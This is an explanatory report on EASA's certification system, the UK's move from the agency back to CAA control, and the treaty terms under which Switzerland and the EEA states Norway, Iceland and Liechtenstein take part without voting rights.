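# The UK's withdrawal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the participation of non-EU states

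## What is EASA, and what did the UK hand over to it?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the Cologne-based EU body that certifies aircraft designs and drafts common safety rules for civil aviation. Its rules and certificates apply in every EU member state and in Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU. The UK helped found the agency in 2002 and stayed in its system until 31 December 2020, eleven months after leaving the EU. During those years the UK's national regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), still licensed pilots and inspected airlines, but it no longer approved the designs of new airliners and engines. It had to resume that work when the UK left EASA.

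### Three states answer for each aircraft

These duties come from the Chicago Convention, a December 1944 treaty that almost every country has joined. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the treaty's 19 annexes, which set the minimum safety standards. Lord Tunnicliffe, a former airline pilot, explained the need for these standards in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2020). He said that whether to build washing machines to a neighbour's standard is a business decision, but that people in London need some assurance that a Boeing 747 built in one country and maintained in another will stay in the air as it flies over them.

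Under the annexes, three states share responsibility for an aircraft. The state of design is the country with jurisdiction over the firm responsible for the design. It approves the design and then, for as long as aircraft of that type fly, studies reports of defects and tells other countries what inspections or repairs are necessary. The state of registry, which gives the aircraft its nationality, issues a certificate of airworthiness for the individual aircraft and must see that it stays fit to fly. The state of the operator supervises the airline's crews, procedures and maintenance arrangements. If an Irish leasing company keeps an Airbus on the Irish register and rents it to a Turkish airline, France is the state of design, Ireland is the state of registry and Turkey is the state of the operator.

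Article 33 of the Convention requires each state to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences of an aircraft's state of registry, provided that the requirements for them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, every country on a route could insist on inspecting every arriving aircraft itself.

That obligation covers visiting aircraft, but it does not require a country to accept a foreign design onto its own register. Before doing so, most countries with an aviation industry carry out their own review, known as validation. Governments sign bilateral safety agreements to shorten these reviews. The UK government's notice *Aviation safety if there’s no Brexit deal* described such agreements as a way for states to recognise each other's safety regimes. How much checking a design needs abroad therefore depends heavily on how much foreign regulators trust the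 one that first approved it.

The EU's member states, not the EU itself, are parties to the Convention, and EASA carries out their State of Design duties on their behalf. This is why CAA staff, when they briefed industry on Brexit, said the UK would be "re-assuming its State of Design responsibilities from EASA".

### How a design gets its certificate

Before EASA will certify a new airliner, a manufacturer in an EASA country has to show that it is competent to design one. It normally does this by obtaining a design organisation approval, which covers its engineers, procedures and internal checks.

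The firm then applies for a type certificate, the approval stating that the design meets safety requirements. EASA and the applicant first settle the certification basis, the exact list of requirements for the design. For a large aeroplane, most of these come from a standard code, CS-25, which includes rules on structural strength, handling and evacuation. EASA writes special conditions for any feature the code does not cover. The requirements in force on the date of application normally hold for five years, so that the firm does not have to keep adapting the design to new rules.

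The applicant then draws up a certification programme, which proposes a method of proof for each requirement, such as a calculation, a laboratory test, a trial on a ground rig or a test flight. EASA decides which of these its own specialists will examine and which it can leave to the applicant's approved engineers. It concentrates on novel or complex features and on those whose failure would do most harm. Proving compliance takes years. The applicant then declares that the design complies, and EASA issues the type certificate if it agrees.

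The certificate covers only the design. The factory needs its own production approval and must confirm that each finished aircraft conforms to the approved design. The state of registry can then issue that aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

Design approval continues long after an aircraft is first delivered. If an airline wants an internet antenna on the roof of its jets, for example, and the change is major, the firm designing it needs a supplemental type certificate unless it holds the original type certificate. To get one, the firm must show that the altered aircraft still meets the requirements. A manufacturer making a major change to its own product applies for a change to the existing certificate. Damage beyond what the manufacturer's manuals cover requires an approved repair design. Approved design firms can approve minor changes and minor repairs themselves, which spares the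 regulator a great deal of routine work.

When a defect threatens safety across a fleet, EASA issues an airworthiness directive, a mandatory instruction to inspect, repair or modify the aircraft. A State of Design therefore needs people who understand products certified decades ago, as well as people who can assess new ones.

### From joint codes to a common agency

For most of the twentieth century, each European country did this work alone. The CAA, which began work in 1972, certified Concorde for commercial service in 1975. In 1979 the UK adopted the first joint European airworthiness code, which covered large transport aircraft. Both dates appear in the Department for Transport's *Report of the strategic review of the CAA* (2008), an independent study by Joe Pilling that is still the fullest account of the handover to EASA.

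According to Pilling, a group of European states formed the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) in 1990 to harmonise their safety standards with one another and with those of the United States. The JAA had no statutory powers. Its members could agree on a common code, but it had legal force only in countries that had adopted it, and certificates remained national. In the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Paul Everitt, chief executive of the aerospace trade body ADS, said that manufacturers bore significant costs under this system because they needed separate certifications for different countries.

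The EU created EASA by regulation in 2002, and the agency opened the following year. Pilling noted that, unlike the JAA's rules, EASA's bind member states, which "cannot opt out". A single EASA certificate replaced the national ones. The agency's remit at first covered the design, production and maintenance of aircraft. Later legislation extended it to flight operations and pilot licensing, and then to aerodromes and air traffic services. The current law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), known as the Basic Regulation. It still leaves some aircraft, including home-built and very rare types, to national control on the ground that they pose little risk to aviation at large.

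Supporters of the agency have credited it with lower costs and safer flying. The abstract of *Civil Aviation Regulation*, a 2017 Royal Aeronautical Society briefing, links the single certification requirement to savings in development time and money. Simon Henley, then the society's president-elect, told MPs that safety had demonstrably improved faster because of EASA. That is hard to establish for the UK. Pilling found that the British fatal accident rate for large passenger jets was about six times better than the world average, in figures going back to the early 1990s, well before EASA opened. The savings from ending repeated national certification are easier to believe.

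### What the CAA gave up and what it kept

The table below follows the division of labour that Pilling set out in Annex D of the 2008 review. It adds the rule-drafting role that EASA had acquired by the time the UK left.

| Task | Who did it for the UK inside EASA |
|---|---|
| Drafting common safety rules | EASA, with CAA experts in its working groups |
| Type certificates and continuing safety of designs | EASA |
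| Approval of design firms | EASA |
| Approval of factories | CAA for UK sites, EASA for sites outside the EU |
| Approval of UK repair firms | CAA |
| Airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft | CAA |
| Licences for pilots, maintenance engineers and air traffic controllers | CAA |
| Oversight of UK airlines, aerodromes and air traffic services | CAA |
| Historic, ex-military, amateur-built and very light aircraft | CAA, under national rules |

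EASA drafted the regulatory texts, and the EU institutions turned the binding ones into law. EASA also audited the national authorities to check that they applied the rules in the same way. The audits addressed a complaint Pilling heard from some British witnesses, that the CAA raised costs for UK operators by enforcing European rules earlier or more strictly than its neighbours did.

Measured by the number of people and firms, most day-to-day regulation stayed with the CAA. In 2008 it oversaw roughly 50,000 active pilots, 12,400 licensed engineers and 950 organisations that designed, built or maintained aircraft. However, its approvals were now recognised more widely. JD Supra's *Brexit and Aviation Safety*, a law firm's briefing, gives the example of a repair company with a maintenance organisation approval, known as Part-145. Once the CAA had issued the approval, the company could work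 on aircraft registered in any EASA state without applying to a second regulator. Henley told MPs that 170 repair stations in the UK also held American licences through EASA's agreement with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The CAA's design work shrank quickly. It told Pilling that its aircraft certification staff fell from 120 in 2003 to 40 in 2008. Some in the industry, which funds the CAA through charges, thought the cut was too small. One organisation argued instead that the CAA's maintenance and manufacturing teams still needed in-house design experience to draw on, because the fields overlap. The CAA expected no further cuts when EASA's remit widened to operations and licensing, because it would still apply those rules in the UK.

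It is less clear how many of the departing specialists moved to Cologne. Tony Hadley, who chaired the Royal Aeronautical Society's committee on unmanned aircraft, said in The Register's *Britain shouldn't turn its back on EU drone regs, warns aerospace boffin* (2017) that the CAA had sacked three-quarters of its people and that the expertise had gone to EASA. He offered no figures, and Pilling's numbers are the better guide for certification staff. The Commons European Scrutiny Committee's *EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)* (2018) notes that Willie Walsh, then head of British Airways' parent group, gave MPs a similar account of lost expertise.

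In 2006, while the transfer was under way, the Commons Transport Committee voiced strong concerns about its effect on safety. Two years later Pilling found the industry calmer, though witnesses still worried that tasks such as safety research and airworthiness directives might be handled by neither EASA nor the CAA. Firms also sometimes had to brief both bodies on the same subject. EASA and the national authorities set up a working group to find such gaps, co-chaired by EASA's executive director and the British member of its management board. Many witnesses wanted to go further and turn the CAA's whole safety department into an agency of EASA, but EASA replied that it had no plans to abolish national regulators.

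### How much the UK contributed to EASA

As Brexit approached, British politicians and trade bodies claimed that the UK had great influence within EASA. Few of these claims can be traced to a published count.

The most reliable figure for the UK's share of EASA staff is from 2008, when 24% were French, 23% German, 12.5% British and 8% Italian, according to Pilling's review for the Department for Transport. That made the UK the third-largest source of staff, with about half the French or German share. Ten years later, the European Scrutiny Committee called the UK, along with France, the largest contributor of both staff and expertise, but it gave no numbers. The British share may have risen in the meantime, but it would have had to roughly double for the statement about staff to be true. In the Lords in 2020, Lord Davies of Gower spoke of "hundreds of British employees" at EASA without giving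 a source.

Estimates of the UK's part in rulemaking are less reliable. According to Bird & Bird's *What will Brexit mean for the aerospace sector*, a law firm's summary of a March 2018 report by the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, the UK supplied a quarter of all safety data and around two-thirds of EASA's safety rulemaking. Two-thirds would be a remarkable share for one of the agency's then 28 EU members, and the summary cites no EASA records to support it. PoliticsHome's *UK 'wants to stay in EU air safety body'* reports that unnamed sources told Sky News the CAA provided 40% of EASA's technical expertise. The sources attributed this figure to a government calculation, but the report does not explain how the calculation measured expertise.

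Accounts of what the UK paid conflict. The chair of the business committee put the annual contribution at £4.5 million, and Everitt agreed in the hearing, although he had told the Lords it was about £1 million. The Department for Transport (2020) stated in a written answer that the UK made no direct contribution. EASA got most of its income from industry fees and the rest from the EU budget and participating states. The £1 million and £4.5 million figures are probably estimates of the UK's share of the EU's payment. The evidence for the UK's share of EASA's workload is only indirect. British firms designed the wings of every Airbus airliner as well as large jet engines, so a good deal of the agency's technical work must have concerned British products.

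The UK's influence probably came more from the quality of its specialists than from their number. EASA seldom took votes and usually settled technical questions by consensus among specialists, which favoured countries that sent good ones. EASA and the European Commission both told Pilling that they valued the CAA's input highly, but he thought the UK could do more and urged the CAA to second more staff to European institutions. By 2020 the CAA had only a few secondees at EASA, and the Department for Transport reported that all had returned. The other British specialists in Cologne were mostly EASA's own employees, and the government left them to decide whether to stay.

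## How do Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part without being in the EU?

Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in EASA under treaties that commit them to apply EU aviation safety law. They contribute to the agency's budget, and their citizens can work for it in Cologne. They sit on its management board but have no vote. All four belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a trade group separate from the EU. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined EASA through the EEA Agreement, which extends the EU single market to them. Switzerland is not in the EEA and joined through its own air transport agreement. All four have much the same position inside the agency, but Switzerland adopts new EU law through a different process from the three EEA states, and different bodies enforce it.

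### What Article 129 requires

Article 129 of the EU's Basic Regulation opens EASA to European states outside the EU ("European third countries"). Such a state must be a party to the Chicago Convention and have an international agreement with the EU under which it has adopted and applies EU law in the fields the regulation covers. Article 66 of the previous regulation, No 216/2008, had the same condition but also mentioned the detailed implementing rules.

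The condition covers every field in the regulation. On a plain reading, a state cannot take part in EASA's type certification while keeping its own rules for pilots.

A state that meets the condition has no right to join, since the EU has to agree to the treaty. Article 129 leaves the "nature and extent" of participation, including money and staff, to that treaty. The four states' own agreements bar them from voting.

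### The EEA route, step by step

The EEA Agreement took effect on 1 January 1994 and now covers the 27 EU members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In its texts, "the EFTA States" means these three, although Switzerland also belongs to EFTA. A new EU regulation binds them only after it has entered the EEA Agreement and then national law, which can take a long time, as it did for the 2018 Basic Regulation.

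The European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the EU governments, adopted the regulation on 4 July 2018, and it took effect in the EU on 11 September. None of the four EFTA states has a seat in either body.

The EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU and the three states decide by consensus, then has to add the act to the annexes of the EEA Agreement. It can attach adaptations, which are wording changes that make the act workable outside the EU. The EU must settle its position before the committee decides. In this case the draft gave the three states places on EASA's management board. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2023) explained that this went beyond a technical adaptation, so the Council had to approve it.

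The Commission made that proposal on 13 March 2023, four and a half years after the regulation took effect in the EU. The Council of the European Union (2023) adopted its position on 24 April, and the Joint Committee adopted Decision No 114/2023 on 28 April, less than seven weeks after the proposal.

National parliaments can still delay a Joint Committee decision. This one was due to take effect on 29 April 2023 or the day after the last state gave notice that it had met its constitutional requirements, whichever was later. Liechtenstein's parliament approved it on 5 October 2023. The Norwegian government did not ask its parliament for consent until 12 April 2024.

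EEA Joint Committee Decision No 114/2023 took effect in Liechtenstein on 16 July 2024, according to the country's official gazette (Liechtensteinisches Landesgesetzblatt, *Kundmachung vom 9. Mai 2023 des Beschlusses Nr. 114/2023 des Gemeinsamen EWR-Ausschusses*, 2024). The decision has a single starting date, which depends on the last notification, so the same date should hold for Norway and Iceland. The regulation therefore took effect in the three states almost six years after it did in the EU.

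The last step is to give the EU rules force in national law. The Norwegian government's *Endringer i luftfartsloven (ubemannet luftfart mv.)*, the bill of April 2024, explains that the EEA Agreement did not transfer lawmaking power to the EU, so an EU regulation has no force in Norway until Norway gives it force. The agreement requires states to take over a regulation "as such", and Norway normally does this with a short national regulation declaring the EU text, with its EEA adaptations, to be Norwegian law. Parliament also had to amend the Aviation Act, largely because the new EU regulation covers drones of any weight, not only those of 150 kg or more as the old one did.

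### What applied during the wait

Regulation 216/2008 remained the law in Norway, although the EU had repealed it in September 2018. *Hørings- og informasjonsbrev* (2024), a May consultation letter from Norway's civil aviation authority, Luftfartstilsynet, describes a workaround. As the EU adopted detailed rules under the new regulation, Norway put them into national law without waiting for the EEA process. Norwegian airlines and repair firms could therefore follow mostly the same rules as their EU competitors, but had to deal with two bodies of law, one for Norway and one for the EU.

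The delay probably did little harm to safety, since firms and inspectors work from the detailed rules day to day. But it left the legal position untidy. In January 2021 the Norwegian authority was still basing decisions on an article of a regulation that the EU had repealed more than two years earlier.

Each version of the EASA regulation has taken longer to enter the EEA Agreement. The first, from 2002, entered in December 2004. Its successor of February 2008 followed in December 2011, and the 2018 regulation in April 2023. Other fields have such delays too. New EU rules on social security took effect for the EFTA side on 1 June 2012, more than two years after they did in the EU.

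In 2023 the Commission proposed adding the Basic Regulation and about 60 related acts to the EEA Agreement. It left out the rules on offshore helicopter flights because the EU still disagreed with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein about the territory to which the Agreement applies. The question matters most to Norway, whose oil and gas platforms depend on helicopters. The Commission recommended going ahead with the rest for the sake of safety and fair competition, and it reserved the EU's position on the helicopter rules.

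### Exceptions for Iceland and for a Scandinavian airline

Most of the adaptations only add the names of EFTA bodies to the text. A few change what a state has to do, and the longest of these concerns Iceland.

ICAO divides the world's airspace into regions, each with its own supplementary procedures. Some EU requirements for air traffic services come from the procedures for the European and Africa-Indian Ocean regions, but Iceland is in the North Atlantic region. The draft decision in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2023) states that those procedures may be "ill-suited or incompatible" there.

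Iceland therefore does not have to meet an EU air traffic requirement that comes from those regions if it follows the North Atlantic procedures. A state that wants to satisfy EASA's rules by an unusual method normally has to give notice, but Iceland does not have to when it follows those procedures. EU air traffic regulations that cover only the other regions do not bind Iceland unless it declares that they apply. This narrow exception does not affect aircraft design, pilot licences or airlines, and it replaces one set of international procedures with another.

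Norway's main concern was Scandinavian Airlines (SAS), which the Scandinavian authorities supervise jointly. Under the Basic Regulation, one authority normally supervises each airline, but Article 62(5) allows certain joint arrangements to continue. The EEA decision extends this permission to arrangements that include an EFTA state. The Norwegian government welcomed the provision as settling a long-disputed question.

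### Who supervises the three EEA states, and who judges them

Within the EU, the Commission checks whether member states apply EU law and can take them to the EU Court of Justice. Under the EEA Agreement, the EFTA Surveillance Authority does the Commission's work for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and the EFTA Court hears the cases it brings. Lawyers call this the two-pillar system.

When EASA audits the aviation regulators of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, it reports to the EFTA Surveillance Authority. EASA must give the Authority the same help it gives the European Commission. The Authority also sends an observer to EASA's management board. If a firm based in Norway breaks the conditions of an EASA certificate, the Authority can fine it, and the firm can challenge the fine in the EFTA Court. The Norwegian government reported in 2024 that the Authority had never used this power.

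EASA's decisions on designs, including type certificates, fall outside the two-pillar system and have direct effect for firms in the EFTA states. A Norwegian manufacturer that objects to one must go first to EASA's internal board of appeal and then to the EU Court of Justice, whose ruling is final. The EFTA states and the Surveillance Authority can also challenge EASA's acts in that court, as EU members can.

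This raises a constitutional problem in Norway, where the constitution is based on the premise that Norwegian bodies will exercise public power. By long-standing practice, parliament can approve a transfer of power by simple majority if the transfer is "lite inngripende", or not very intrusive. The Supreme Court has listed factors for judging this, including how technical the power is and whether Norway can step in if a decision has harmful effects. The government applied the test to three new provisions of the 2018 regulation.

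- **Article 65** lets an airline or other aviation firm with substantial operations in several states ask EASA to supervise it in place of its national authority. The national authority has 180 days to refuse, on the ground that losing the work would weaken its own ability to do its job.
- **Article 66** deals with a national regulator that fails badly and persistently. If it does not correct the faults and safety is at risk, EASA and the state draw up a temporary assistance programme. If that fails as well, the state must transfer the tasks it cannot perform or take other measures to put things right.
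- **Article 80** gives EASA the approval of equipment for air traffic services and of the firms that design and make it.

The Norwegian government considered each transfer minor. It argued that the rules are technical and leave the regulator little discretion, and that Norwegian experts help write them. It thought a takeover under Article 66 very unlikely because EASA had inspected the Norwegian authority for 18 years without finding any serious and lasting failure.

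### The Icelandic pension case

A dispute over an EASA employee's pension shows how the EFTA system deals with a state that may have broken the rules. The EEA adaptations allow EASA to hire citizens of the EFTA states, and EU staff rules let new employees transfer pension rights from previous jobs into the EU scheme.

According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Reasoned Opinion*, an Icelander working for EASA asked for such a transfer. Iceland's Social Insurance Administration replied that pension rights earned in Iceland could not be moved to other countries. The refusal covered both state pensions and occupational funds. In January 2019 he asked again, this time about his occupational pensions, and got no answer.

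The Surveillance Authority took Iceland to the EFTA Court on 26 November 2024. Its *Application* (2024) asked the court to declare that Iceland's practice broke either Article 29(1) of Regulation 216/2008 or the EEA guarantee of free movement for workers, or both. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) is dated 16 June 2026, more than seven years after the employee's second request. A right to work at EASA is worth less to people in mid-career if they cannot take their pensions with them, and such a slow remedy is of limited use to them.

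### The Swiss route

Switzerland takes part under its air transport agreement with the EU, signed in 1999. An annex lists the EU acts that Switzerland applies. A joint committee of Swiss and EU representatives updates the annex, and both sides must agree to any change. Switzerland joined EASA on 1 December 2006, as the trade publication AIN reported in *Switzerland joins EASA*. The three EEA states were already taking part.

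*Decision No 1/2025 of the Joint European Union/Switzerland Air Transport Committee* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) contains the current annex. The committee adopted the decision on 16 January 2025, and the new annex replaced the whole of the previous one from 1 February.

The Swiss process can be fast. The new annex included the AI Act's amendment to the Basic Regulation less than seven months after the EU published that act. Two sets of airline rules that the EU published on 17 December 2020 applied in Switzerland the next day. The committee can act this quickly when both sides want the same thing, but the existing agreement does not oblige Switzerland to accept every new EU act.

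Switzerland has no counterpart to the EFTA Surveillance Authority. The annex gives EASA the same powers in Switzerland as in the EU. It also gives the Commission specific powers there, including fining the holders of EASA certificates and ruling on whether a state may keep an emergency measure or temporary exemption that departs from the common rules. Under the agreement, only the EU Court of Justice can rule on the validity of decisions that EU institutions take in this way. Disputes between Switzerland and the EU over the agreement itself go to the joint committee.

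As a result, the Commission can fine a Swiss firm directly but not a Norwegian one. The Swiss state faces less outside enforcement than Norway, because no equivalent of the EFTA Court can declare that it has failed to apply the rules.

Both arrangements limit EASA's international role. The agency may help the four states meet their duties under international agreements, but it gains no wider authority to act on their behalf. If EASA certifies a Swiss design, Switzerland still has its own obligations as the State of Design under the Chicago Convention.

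In December 2024, Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a wider package of agreements that would change the Swiss terms. It would commit Switzerland to dynamic alignment in air transport, which means adopting relevant EU law, in principle, as that law changes. Swiss experts would have a say while the EU was drafting the law. An arbitration panel would decide disputes that the joint committee could not settle. If deciding a case required interpreting EU law, the panel would have to ask the EU Court of Justice for a ruling. Switzerland could still refuse a new act, but the EU could then take proportionate countermeasures. The package needs the approval of the Swiss parliament and can go to a popular vote. The present terms apply until it takes effect.

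### The terms compared

The table lists the terms in the EEA decision and the Swiss annex. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein share a column because their terms differ only in details such as Iceland's air traffic exception.

| | Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on EASA's management board | Yes, one for each state | Yes |
| Vote on the board | No | No |
| Committee that assists the Commission | Full participation without a vote | Not a member state for the committee's procedures, so no vote |
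| Expert groups | The Commission consults their experts before it adopts delegated acts | Same, under a general clause treating Switzerland as a member state |
| Budget contribution | A share of the EU's payment to EASA, based on the size of their economies | A flat 0.2% of the budget not covered by fees, plus a share based on ICAO contributions |
| Jobs at EASA | Open to their citizens | Open to its citizens |
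| Enforcement against firms with EASA certificates | EFTA Surveillance Authority can impose fines | Commission can impose fines |
| Supervision of the state | EFTA Surveillance Authority, with EASA inspections | Joint committee, with EASA inspections and some Commission decisions |
| Court | EFTA Court for fines and for cases against the state; EU Court of Justice for EASA's decisions | EU Court of Justice for decisions of EU bodies; Swiss courts for Swiss decisions |

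The Swiss annex sets out its budget formula in full. Let S be the part of EASA's budget that industry fees and charges do not cover. The number of associated states is a, and the number of EU members is b. Switzerland's contribution to ICAO's budget is c, and C is the total that the EU members and the associated states pay to ICAO. Switzerland then pays:

S × 0.2% + S × [1 − (a + b) × 0.2%] × c/C

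The formula treats every participating country as if it paid a flat 0.2% of S plus a share of the rest in proportion to its ICAO contribution, although the EU pays for its members out of its own budget. With four associated states and 27 EU members, the flat shares come to 6.2% of S, which leaves 93.8% to divide. For illustration, if S were €50 million and Switzerland paid 4% of the countries' ICAO total, it would owe €100,000 plus about €1.88 million.

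The EEA states' contribution is based on gross domestic product, following the general method of the EEA Agreement. A country that pays more does not gain more influence under either method.

### Are they rule-takers?

All four states are rule-takers, meaning that they apply rules on which they have no vote. The EEA decision gives Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein the "same rights and obligations as EU Member States, except for the right to vote" on the management board. The Swiss annex contains almost identical wording. How much the lack of a vote disadvantages them depends on the kind of decision.

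Being outside the EU disadvantages these countries most when the EU makes the framework law. In 2018, the European Parliament and the Council decided to bring every drone under EU rules and to create a procedure for dealing with failing regulators. Norway could discuss these changes with the Commission and with friendly governments, but it had no seat in the negotiations on the final text. By the time the regulation reached the Joint Committee, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein could negotiate adaptations but could not reopen the main choices.

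Having no vote matters less for detailed technical rules, because specialists from the non-voting states help EASA to draft them. Since EASA has seldom taken votes on technical questions, a good argument from a Norwegian engineer can count for as much as one from a French engineer. A shortage of staff may be a bigger handicap than the lack of a vote, since a small regulator cannot send an expert to every working group, whether or not its country belongs to the EU.

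The Norwegian government's 2024 bill offers some support for this view, as the transport ministry wrote that it knew of no particular Norwegian need that the rule-making had failed to meet. This is weak evidence, because the ministry wanted parliament's consent, and equal participation would help to show that the transfer of power was minor. The ministry may also have been unaware of problems because nobody had looked for them. The remark comes from a passage on air traffic equipment, a field in which Norway has few firms.

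The exceptions the four have obtained do not prove much about their influence inside EASA either. Norway got what it wanted on joint supervision of SAS, but Denmark and Sweden shared its interest and could vote. Iceland obtained its air traffic exception in the negotiations on the EEA decision, which needed the consent of all three EFTA states.

The EEA states have a kind of veto because the Joint Committee cannot add an act without their consent. The offshore helicopter rules stayed out of the 2023 package because of the dispute over territory, and the EU let the rest go ahead. But the EEA Agreement allows the affected part of an annex to be suspended if the two sides cannot agree on a new act, and under Article 129 a place in EASA depends on applying the EU's aviation law. A state can win a delay or a narrow exception by threatening to refuse, but it would put its own participation at risk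 if it used the veto against a central part of the safety rules.

The Norwegian government also pointed to a safeguard in Article 70 of the Basic Regulation. A state may depart from the common rules at once if it faces a serious safety risk that the existing rules cannot deal with, as long as its response is proportionate. It must immediately inform the Commission, EASA and the other states. If the measure lasts longer than eight months, the Commission reviews it, and the state must withdraw it if it does not meet the conditions. A state cannot use this safeguard to avoid a rule that is only expensive or unsuited to local conditions.

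When the EU negotiates mutual recognition of certificates with a country outside the system, it must keep Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein informed and try to get them the same terms or a chance to join. It must also try to get Switzerland a similar offer. None of the four can be sure that the other country will agree, or agree in time.

When the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) began to apply on 1 January 2021, it did not cover Norway, and there had been no time to conclude a matching agreement. The Norwegian Civil Aviation Authority's *Decision on acceptance of certain aviation safety certificates of the United Kingdom* (2021) therefore accepted the UK certificates that EASA accepted under the TCA, on the same conditions, for aircraft on the Norwegian register. The authority warned that Norwegian firms would otherwise be at a disadvantage to their EU competitors. The decision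 is dated 14 January but applied from 1 January.

The four EFTA participants can keep their own aviation safety agreements with outside countries. The Basic Regulation required EU member states to end or adjust theirs by 12 September 2021, but the four are exempt. Their agreements with the EU commit them only to try to conclude deals that match the EU's.

### How looser agreements differ

Most countries that cooperate with EASA do not take part in it. Under a bilateral safety agreement with the EU, a foreign country keeps its own aviation law and regulator and does not have to contribute to EASA's general budget. It has no seat on the management board, and EASA's certificates do not automatically apply there. The agreement lists which certificates each side will accept from the other and on what conditions, so some designs still need validation.

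A working arrangement is more limited still. EASA makes it directly with another regulator to settle practical matters, such as how their staff will share information. Participating states can have one too, because Article 129 allows EASA to use working arrangements to put those states' treaties into practice.

The aviation part of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement works as a bilateral safety agreement. The UK accepted it after rejecting the terms on which the four EFTA states take part in EASA.

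## Why did the UK leave instead of staying on similar terms?

The UK left EASA because Boris Johnson's government would not apply EU law or accept the authority of the EU Court of Justice after Brexit, and no state takes part in the agency without doing both. His predecessor, Theresa May, had been willing to accept both for aviation, but the EU doubted from the start that her wider conditions for Brexit allowed it. When talks on the future relationship opened in March 2020, neither side was asking for British participation.

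### From the referendum to the announcement

The UK voted to leave the EU in June 2016. Prime Minister Theresa May then set conditions for Brexit, three of which affected EASA: British control over regulation, no role for the EU Court of Justice, and an end to the free movement of people. For more than a year her government published little about aviation safety.

The CAA openly wanted to stay. Its chief executive, Andrew Haines, said in September 2017 that he had never seen such broad agreement on an issue in his eight years in the sector. He said the CAA had deliberately not planned for an independent system because it would be "misleading to suggest that's a viable option". The Commons European Scrutiny Committee quoted the speech in *Documents considered by the Committee on 21 February 2018* (UK Parliament, 2018).

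Ministers later gave a different account. The September 2018 notice *Aviation safety if there's no Brexit deal* said the CAA had been preparing since the referendum to take over EASA's tasks. The Department for Transport repeated this in 2020 and added that the CAA had recruited staff for the purpose. The CAA may have made contingency plans for essential tasks while declining to design a full replacement, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

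The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know early whether the UK would stay in EASA, because it relied on the agency's oversight of British manufacturers. If that oversight ended, the FAA warned, it would have to assess the manufacturers one at a time. In December 2017 Sky News and the Financial Times reported that the government planned to tell the EU it wished to remain in EASA. In a letter to the European Scrutiny Committee that month, Baroness Sugg, the aviation minister, called remaining "beneficial" but described it as one option for the negotiations.

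In her *PM speech on our future economic partnership with the European Union* on 2 March 2018, May proposed exploring associate membership of the EU's medicines, chemicals and aviation safety agencies. According to extracts published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, she accepted that the UK would have to follow the agencies' rules, contribute money and respect the EU court's remit in those areas. In return, a product would need only one series of approvals, in one country. Airlines UK (2018), the trade body for British carriers, welcomed the plan and cited Switzerland as a precedent. The government's white paper that July again proposed taking part in EASA, as International Airport Review's *UK exit from the EU and its impact on the UK* reported.

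Manufacturers worried that the politics would leave too little time for the practical work. In June 2018 the trade bodies ADS and GAMA wrote to Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator. In their letter, *UK and EU27 need to allow technical planning conversations* (2018), they asked him to let EASA and the CAA start technical talks separately from the main negotiations. They reminded him that the transfer of powers to EASA in 2003 had grounded some aircraft because nobody had thought through every case.

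Johnson replaced May in July 2019. The political declaration he agreed with the EU in October provided for cooperation on aviation safety. He won a large majority in December, and the UK left the EU on 31 January 2020. On 27 February his government published its negotiating position, *The Future Relationship with the EU* (2020), which the Department for Transport later described as ruling out participation in EASA.

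Many in the industry learned of the decision eight days later, on 6 March, when Grant Shapps, the transport secretary, told reporters in Washington, "We will leave EASA" (Aviation Week, *UK will leave EASA says British transportation secretary*, 2020). His department confirmed it over the weekend. AIN's *Industry troubled UK government confirms EASA departure* (2020) called the decision an "abrupt change in policy". A member of the Lords asked whether the government had formally consulted the aerospace sector beforehand. The department replied that there had been "regular and open engagement" but did not say whether there had been a formal consultation.

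### The government's case

Shapps's main argument was about sovereignty. He told Aviation Week that an independent nation "can't be subject to the rules and laws made by somebody else", and said the UK could not accept rulings from the EU court, just as the United States would not. The Department for Transport gave the same reason, saying that the Prime Minister had ruled out any application of EU law in the UK and any jurisdiction for the court, and that staying in EASA would have meant accepting both.

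Opponents replied that the EU court hardly mattered in practice. Lord Whitty said in a Lords debate in March 2020 that appeals to it had hardly ever happened (Hansard). Paul Everitt, chief executive of ADS, told MPs in November 2017 that he could not recall any ruling on aerospace and thought EASA had faced about three disputes in five years (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, *Leaving the EU*, 2017). This suggests that the court's jurisdiction would have had little practical effect on the UK, but the government objected to the jurisdiction itself. Everitt also suggested that non-EU participants avoid direct oversight by the court through arbitration committees. He was wrong about EASA's own decisions on designs, on which the court has the last word even for a Norwegian firm.

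The lack of a vote strengthened the government's case for leaving. The UK had already lost its part in EASA's decisions when it left the EU in January 2020, though it still had to apply the rules until the end of the year. Under terms like Norway's, it could have returned to the management board and the expert groups, but it would still have had to follow rules it couldn't vote on. The Department for Transport described the UK's aviation network as the world's third largest. Accepting such terms permanently would have been harder to defend for a country with that much aviation than for Iceland or Liechtenstein.

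Shapps also wanted British law to be "particularly forward-leaning in technology and automation". He expected the first aircraft the CAA certified itself to include air taxis, and he had met Joby Aviation, an American company developing one. Jan Walulik, an aviation lawyer, argued in *The UK’s independent aviation safety regulator will come at a cost* (2020) that even EU members can make their own rules where the EU has been slow to harmonise, as some did for drones. But the UK could not have issued its own type certificate for an air taxi while it stayed in EASA, because EASA certifies new designs for all its participants. Leaving therefore gave the UK a new freedom, though its commercial value is less certain, since a manufacturer that wants to sell in the EU also needs EASA's approval.

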